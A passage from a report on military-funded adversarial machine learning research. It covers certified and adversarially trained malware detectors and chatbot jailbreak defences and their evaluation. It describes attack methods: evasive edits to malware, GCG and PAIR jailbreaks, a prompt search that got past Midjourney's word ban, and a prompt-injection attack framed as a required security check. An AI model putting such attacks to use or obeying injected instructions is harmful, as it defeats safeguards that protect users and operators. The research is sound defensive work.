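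Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, a widely used neural network for malware detection, on two collections of Windows files. For the first, Sleipnir2, they took malware from a public repository and harmless files from a Windows 7 machine with more than 300 software packages. The second, VTFeed, comes from two weeks of files sent in 2020 to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus products.

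| Collection | Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
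| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

At 99.5 percent deletion on Sleipnir2, the detector was both correct and certified against 128 edits on 91 percent of the test files. The median radius of 137 bytes is one short of the theoretical maximum, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. Surprisingly, a detector can work on one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that signs of malware may recur throughout a file or survive deletion, as the relative frequency of each byte value does, and that these collections may be easy. VTFeed was harder, and a radius of 68 bytes reduced accuracy by 12 points there, compared with less than one point on Sleipnir2.

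A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06 percent of a typical file in the collection, but small edits can matter. Security companies also detect malware with YARA rules, which look for specific patterns in a file. Huang and colleagues ran one company's rules on a sample of VTFeed and found that 83 percent of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could evade most of those rules with edits small enough for RS-Del to certify against.

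Malware authors want their files to pass as harmless, while few people want harmless files to look malicious. The team therefore changed the share of copies that must be judged malicious before the whole file is. When 5 percent was enough, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless files. Error rates barely changed, because the researchers also made the underlying detector less likely to call a copy malicious.

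When 4,000 copies are too few to decide a close vote, the detector gives no answer. This happened with 0.2 percent of Sleipnir2 files at 99.5 percent deletion and 3.4 percent at 99.9 percent. An organisation could pass such files to an analyst.

Smoothing also takes far more computing. With unoptimised code, certifying the VTFeed test files took 500 hours, or about a minute each, while the ordinary detector classified all of them in four minutes.

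### Attacks beyond the certificate

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks on the ordinary detector and on a smoothed one with 97 percent deletion. They did not limit the number of edits, and they adapted the attacks that need access to a model's internals to work against smoothing. They counted an attack on a file as successful if any of five attempts got the file past the detector.

| Attack | Median size of change | Success on Sleipnir2: ordinary, smoothed | Success on VTFeed: ordinary, smoothed |
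|---|---|---|---|
| Editing header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% |
| Editing an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Moving code within the file | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 56.7% | 94.1%, 74.5% |
| Filling space the program doesn't use | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 85.3% | 96.0%, 43.9% |
| Appending parts of harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2%, 54.1% | 76.2%, 100% |

Attacks small enough for a certificate to cover hardly worked on the undefended detector. The attacks that did work were more than a hundred times too large for a certificate, and smoothing sometimes helped against them and sometimes made things worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that very large additions drown out the signs of malware. This fits how the method works, since adding two megabytes to a small program means that most of the bytes in every damaged copy come from the addition.

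Smoothing did better against attackers who prepared their files using the ordinary detector and then tried them on the smoothed one. In these attacks, moving code and filling unused space succeeded at most 2.9 percent of the time, though appending parts of harmless programs still worked on nearly every file.

### From malware to text

The Melbourne researchers later applied the same idea to written language, where an attacker might add, remove or replace words to get spam past a filter. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the certificate to classifiers with more than two possible answers. On film reviews averaging 231 words, it certified its answers against a median of two word edits, and accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.3 percent. It did better on a collection of satirical and genuine news, where the median was eight edits and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Reviews are harder to certify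 because a single adjective can determine the whole opinion, so some small edits should change the answer.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length. This required a new proof, because an attacker who adds words also changes the rate. The average certified radius was more than 50 percent larger than with fixed-rate methods, and accuracy was at most two points lower. *AdaptDel* also reports that the number of altered texts a typical certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is equivalent to only roughly four or five more edits, since each extra edit multiplies the count by several million in *CERT-ED*'s results.

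*AdaptDel* acknowledges the Australian Research Council, not the MURI award. Its experiments covered only text, but the method might also improve malware certificates because program files, like text, vary greatly in length.

### Training on attacks that work

Lucas and colleagues used adversarial training, the other main approach. They kept the min-max formula but limited the attacker in the inner step to changes that keep the program working. The Wisconsin team's MURI award helped fund this research, as did an earlier MURI, the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and others.

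Finding such changes could take from 30 seconds to a few hours per file, and training needs a great many attacked files. Lucas and colleagues spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. They also trained on weak versions of the attacks. Training on a single round of code-moving, which took 28 seconds per file, reduced that attack's success from 90 to 30 percent. Ten rounds took 101 seconds per file and reduced it to 9 percent.

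They then attacked the finished detectors at full strength, with up to 200 rounds and complete knowledge of each model:

| Attack | Success against the original detector | Best result after training on that attack | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacing instructions with equivalents | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding bytes that never run | 84% | 30% | 21% |

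The detector trained on all three attacks caught 91.2 percent of unaltered malware at the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, down from 96.1 percent for the original detector. Training on altered files helped when the changes were chosen to fool the detector, but not when the same kinds of changes were made at random.

Both papers tested code-moving attacks on VTFeed, with the same number of files and attempts. Smoothing cut the success rate from 94.1 to 74.5 percent, and adversarial training cut it from 90 to 5 percent. The comparison is rough, since the false-alarm settings differed and a higher deletion rate might have changed the smoothed result. Still, adversarial training did far better here, although it has no proof behind it. Its weakness is attacks left out of the training. Against a different mix of alterations, the detector trained on all three attacks was right 49 percent of the time,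 compared with 23 percent for the original detector. Engineers could also smooth an adversarially trained detector, since RS-Del's proof holds for any underlying detector, but Huang and colleagues did not try it.

Much of the same group soon found a faster method. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that training files apparently don't have to run, even though an attacker's files do. They overwrote selected bytes with whatever would most mislead the detector, in a pattern resembling real attacks, and trained on the broken files. An earlier version of the idea in the 2023 paper had given weaker protection and reduced malware detection by about ten points. The improved version produced detectors that were on average 54 percent more robust and 7 percent more accurate than those produced by adversarial training,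 with 91 percent less computing. It could keep the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks below 20 percent while still catching more than 95 percent of malware.

### People and bots

A detector is useful only if people act sensibly on its output. Scott Brown, a psychologist at the University of Newcastle in Australia, told the Batemans Bay Post that the bots only make recommendations, and that teams sometimes perform poorly because people don't trust the bots. The Wisconsin team wrote in its proposal that little was known about how to manage or improve such teams (quoted in Tkacik, 2021, *CyLab researchers awarded MURI grant to study human-bot teams*).

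The team planned to study how people work with bots, but the universities' announcements report no such experiment. The announcements therefore leave open whether analysts would make better decisions if, for instance, a detector showed them its certified radius.

According to UC San Diego, the AutoCoMBOT project would treat learning by many distributed agents as a set of problems about graphs (networks of connected points) and use them to derive new bounds, attacks and defences. It would also study how to assemble teams of people and bots, and develop agents that examine their own weaknesses, adapt during use and deceive attackers. The project's page lists no papers, experimental results or award number.

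## Did the work reach other researchers and military assurance?

The best-documented link runs from a Navy MURI award on the theory of deep learning to research on chatbot security. The influence of the three Army projects is less well documented, and in their papers and announcements the teams name no fielded military system that uses their methods. Influence is easy to overstate because sponsored work may go unused, and researchers often cite or use work that the sponsor did not fund.

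### A theory award and an attack on an image generator

In the round that funded Lee's team, the Navy chose Richard Baraniuk of Rice University to lead "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning". His partner institutions were Maryland, Texas A&M, Carnegie Mellon, Wisconsin–Madison and UCLA, according to the Department of Defense's award list. The topic was mathematical methods rather than attacks, but Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland also works on security.

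At least one of the group's papers, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges funding from "the ONR MURI program" (ONR is the Office of Naval Research), a separate Navy grant, the National Science Foundation and Capital One Bank. The paper doesn't specify which MURI award, but it is likely Baraniuk's.

In the paper, Wen and colleagues present PEZ, a method for writing prompts automatically. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a program can't change it by tiny amounts as it can a pixel. PEZ gives each token a set of adjustable numbers. At every step, it finds the real tokens closest to those numbers, measures how well they work as a prompt, and uses the result to adjust the numbers. Small adjustments add up until a different token becomes the closest.

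Most of the uses were harmless, such as shortening prompts for image generators. But the team also tried PEZ on Midjourney, a commercial generator that had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without using the word. Banning more words would not have helped much, since an attacker could run the search again.

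### Four defences for chatbots

Seven months later, several researchers who had worked on PEZ turned to defence in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which cited PEZ as an early automated attack on text systems. The September 2023 version has no acknowledgements, so the paper doesn't count as MURI-funded work here.

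They tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. They used an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds 20 tokens of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Matt Fredrikson, a member of the Wisconsin-led Army team, was one of GCG's four inventors. On Vicuna, a small open chatbot, GCG raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5 to 79 percent.

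The first defence was a filter for improbable text. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th one. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10; if the probability were one in 10,000, as might happen with gibberish, it would be 10,000. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity in a collection of ordinary harmful requests, so that the filter would flag prompts for gibberish and not for their subject. The filter caught at least 99 percent of the GCG prompts on all five chatbots.

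An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. Giving fluency a weight of 10 percent got nearly all attacks past the basic filter. A stricter version, which checks ten tokens at a time, still stopped about 80 percent of them, and the attacks became much weaker. The researchers had expected the opposite because attackers working with images usually have little trouble pursuing two goals at once.

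The stricter filter also flagged 8.9 percent of harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting flagged prompts would be impractical, and suggested passing them to a second defence instead.

Paraphrasing could be that second defence. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the target chatbot received it, which usually removed the gibberish. GCG's success rate fell to 5 percent on Vicuna, the same as with no attack, and from 96 to 33 percent on another chatbot, Guanaco. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by roughly 10 to 15 percent, and it was easier to defeat than filtering. The researchers had full access to a paraphrasing model and found a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly.

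A third, milder defence split words into unusual pieces, such as "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79 to 52 percent, but it made the chatbot more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

Adversarial training was the least effective defense. It needs a fresh attack for each training example, and a single GCG attack can take hours. The Wisconsin team had a similar problem with malware and trained on weaker, faster attacks. Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people, which take little compute but don't resemble the gibberish GCG produces. In their best run, training reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95 percent to 89 percent, and that of requests with a GCG attack added from 96 percent to 95 percent.

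### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Jain and colleagues thought that filters might work better against attacks on text than on images because text attacks require so much more computing. They left open whether that would last.

It lasted about a month, until Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and tries again. Each successful attack took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, compared with 1.8 hours on a specialised processor for GCG. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter based on Jain and colleagues' design lowered its success rate on Vicuna only from 88 to 81 percent. The same filter lowered GCG's success rate from 56 to 3 percent.

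Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, included the filter as a standard defence. They compared it with SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random in several copies of a prompt, much as the Wisconsin team's detector deletes bytes from copies of a file. A third defence, Erase-and-Check, removes tokens and has a safety model examine what is left. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

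| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| A popular handwritten template | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Handwritten template plus random search | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |

None of the attackers knew about the defences. The researchers had found the prompts on an undefended chatbot and then reused them, so an informed attacker would probably do better.

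In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against informed attackers, designing attacks for each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90 percent of the time in these tests. The attack methods included reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

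Several of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that a chatbot processes for a user. Two of these defences only change the prompt. One puts special markers around the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request at the end. Their failure rate was as low as 1 percent against a fixed list of known attacks, but above 95 percent for both against the adaptive search. One successful attack described the malicious task as a security check that the chatbot had to finish before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the attack presents the malicious task as part of carrying out that request.

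Nasr and colleagues found that attacks like GCG, which use a model's gradients to adjust text, are still unreliable. This supports part of Jain and colleagues' diagnosis, but the unreliability of these attacks no longer offers much protection because attackers have better methods.

Researchers still use the filter to test attacks. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its new attack against both the filter and SmoothLLM. The Maryland group's work has therefore reached other researchers, mainly as a baseline rather than as a reliable way to protect a chatbot.

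### What the federal taxonomy cites

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference work on attacks and defences to give the field a common vocabulary. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove properties of a network. The Wisconsin team applied the first two to malware, but Vassilev and colleagues credit both methods to other researchers, who developed them before the Army made its award.

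The taxonomy also cites members of the Army-funded teams:

- Jha and Fredrikson co-wrote a 2015 paper on using a model's confidence scores to recover private information.
- Jha and Chaudhuri co-wrote a 2020 paper on copying a model by querying it.
- Koushanfar co-wrote a 2019 paper on detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks.
- Fredrikson co-wrote a paper on a faster way to verify neural networks, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the methods that extended verification to larger networks.

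All four papers first appeared before the 2021 awards, so those awards can't have paid for the original work. The papers do show that the Army chose researchers who were already influential.

The taxonomy also cites the PAIR paper and *JailbreakBench*, which both have Penn authors, but these citations probably aren't evidence of a link to Lee's team. None of those authors was among the team's seven named members. *JailbreakBench* acknowledges ARO support for two of its Penn authors, Patrick Chao and Edgar Dobriban, but it doesn't give an award number, and ARO funds a great deal of research outside the MURI programme.

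### From basic research to military testing

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) aimed to produce a new generation of defences, a more practical goal than MURI's. Goldstein led one of its teams. According to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*, the team planned to develop training methods that resist evasion and poisoning, and theory to explain the attacks. The group had already studied clothing that hides its wearer from person-tracking software, altered audio that evades copyright detectors, and fake market orders that confuse trading bots.

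These attacks are closer to what a military system might face than the slight changes in pixel brightness used in many image experiments. They are hard to credit to one sponsor because Goldstein's group had money from the Navy and DARPA for related work, and methods and students move between projects in the same laboratory.

DARPA has since started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems and assesses how robust they are. This brings the research closer to military testing than MURI or GARD did.

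The Pentagon had begun to discuss in 2020 what such tests should measure. The Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Kickoff Workshop* (2020) took place online over two days in July, under Jill Crisman, then the department's technical director for AI. Only government staff and contractors could register. The agenda covered robust AI, system security and gaps in basic knowledge. A certificate or prediction set might help to answer some of the organisers' questions, such as whether one measure of robustness could suit every system, and how the results should affect an "authority to operate", the formal approval a system needs before the military uses it.

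The Wisconsin team's deletion certificate and the Penn team's prediction sets give partial answers:

| What a tester might ask | Deletion certificate for malware | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an attack to succeed? | Attacks within the certified number of edits fail, with 95% confidence for each certificate. Larger attacks may succeed. | Not known. The error rate applies to inputs like the calibration examples, not to ones an attacker picks. |
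| Does the measure suit other systems? | It suits files and text, where counting edits makes sense. | It suits most classifiers, if labelled examples are available. |
| Does an update require a new assessment? | Yes. A retrained detector may vote differently. | Yes, if the model or the conditions change. |
| Are the training data trustworthy? | Not covered. | Not covered, and tampering with the calibration examples would invalidate the guarantee. |

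Military requirements go well beyond these answers. In a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon called for testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. An engineer could submit a certificate as evidence, but it would cover only one component and one kind of attack. A drone could identify every vehicle correctly and still fail because someone jammed its radio or its operator misread the screen.

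The NIST taxonomy does not set a pass mark either. Its guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. An official would still have to decide whether, for example, a certified radius of 130 bytes is enough for a particular network.

### The dispute over practical value

Supporters of basic research can argue that its benefits are hard to trace because they come mainly through people and ideas. Goldstein's group is their best example. It received Navy money for theory and DARPA money for security, and its simple filter is still used as a test three years later. Fredrikson, from the Wisconsin team, helped invent the attack that made the filter necessary.

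This argument is plausible but hard to test, because both researchers already worked on security and nobody can know what they would have done without MURI funding. If any later success by a funded researcher counts in the programme's favour, almost no award could count as a failure.

Critics can point to Jain and colleagues, who argued that the field's focus on small changes had "outlived" its usefulness. The restriction made sense for images, where it let researchers compare defences fairly. But nobody checks each chatbot prompt for odd wording, so an attacker has little reason to keep changes small. Attackers can also get around a defence against one kind of change by switching to another. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, and asked whether researchers could one day certify the minimum computation a successful attack requires.

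Attacks outside the laboratory also support the critics. Vassilev and colleagues describe how ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found about 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

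The phishing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. It would have excluded any optimised attack that made the detector confidently classify a page as safe. Criminals also tend to use the easiest method that works, so better defences against simple tricks might lead them to use more sophisticated ones.

The criticism also applies less to the Wisconsin team's certificate than to certificates for images, because the team never assumed that an attacker's changes had to be invisible. The main weakness of the Wisconsin certificate is its small size.

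Researchers also disagree about secrecy, which matters more to an army than to most companies. Jain and colleagues argued that researchers undervalue defences whose details are hidden from the attacker, and cited Apple's Face ID as a commercial system that relies partly on secrecy. The Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Working Group took the opposite view in its agenda: "Defense through obscurity is not viable". Nasr and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with ample computing power, and don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That assumption is safer for military equipment, because an enemy that captures a drone may be able to copy the model inside and attack it for months.
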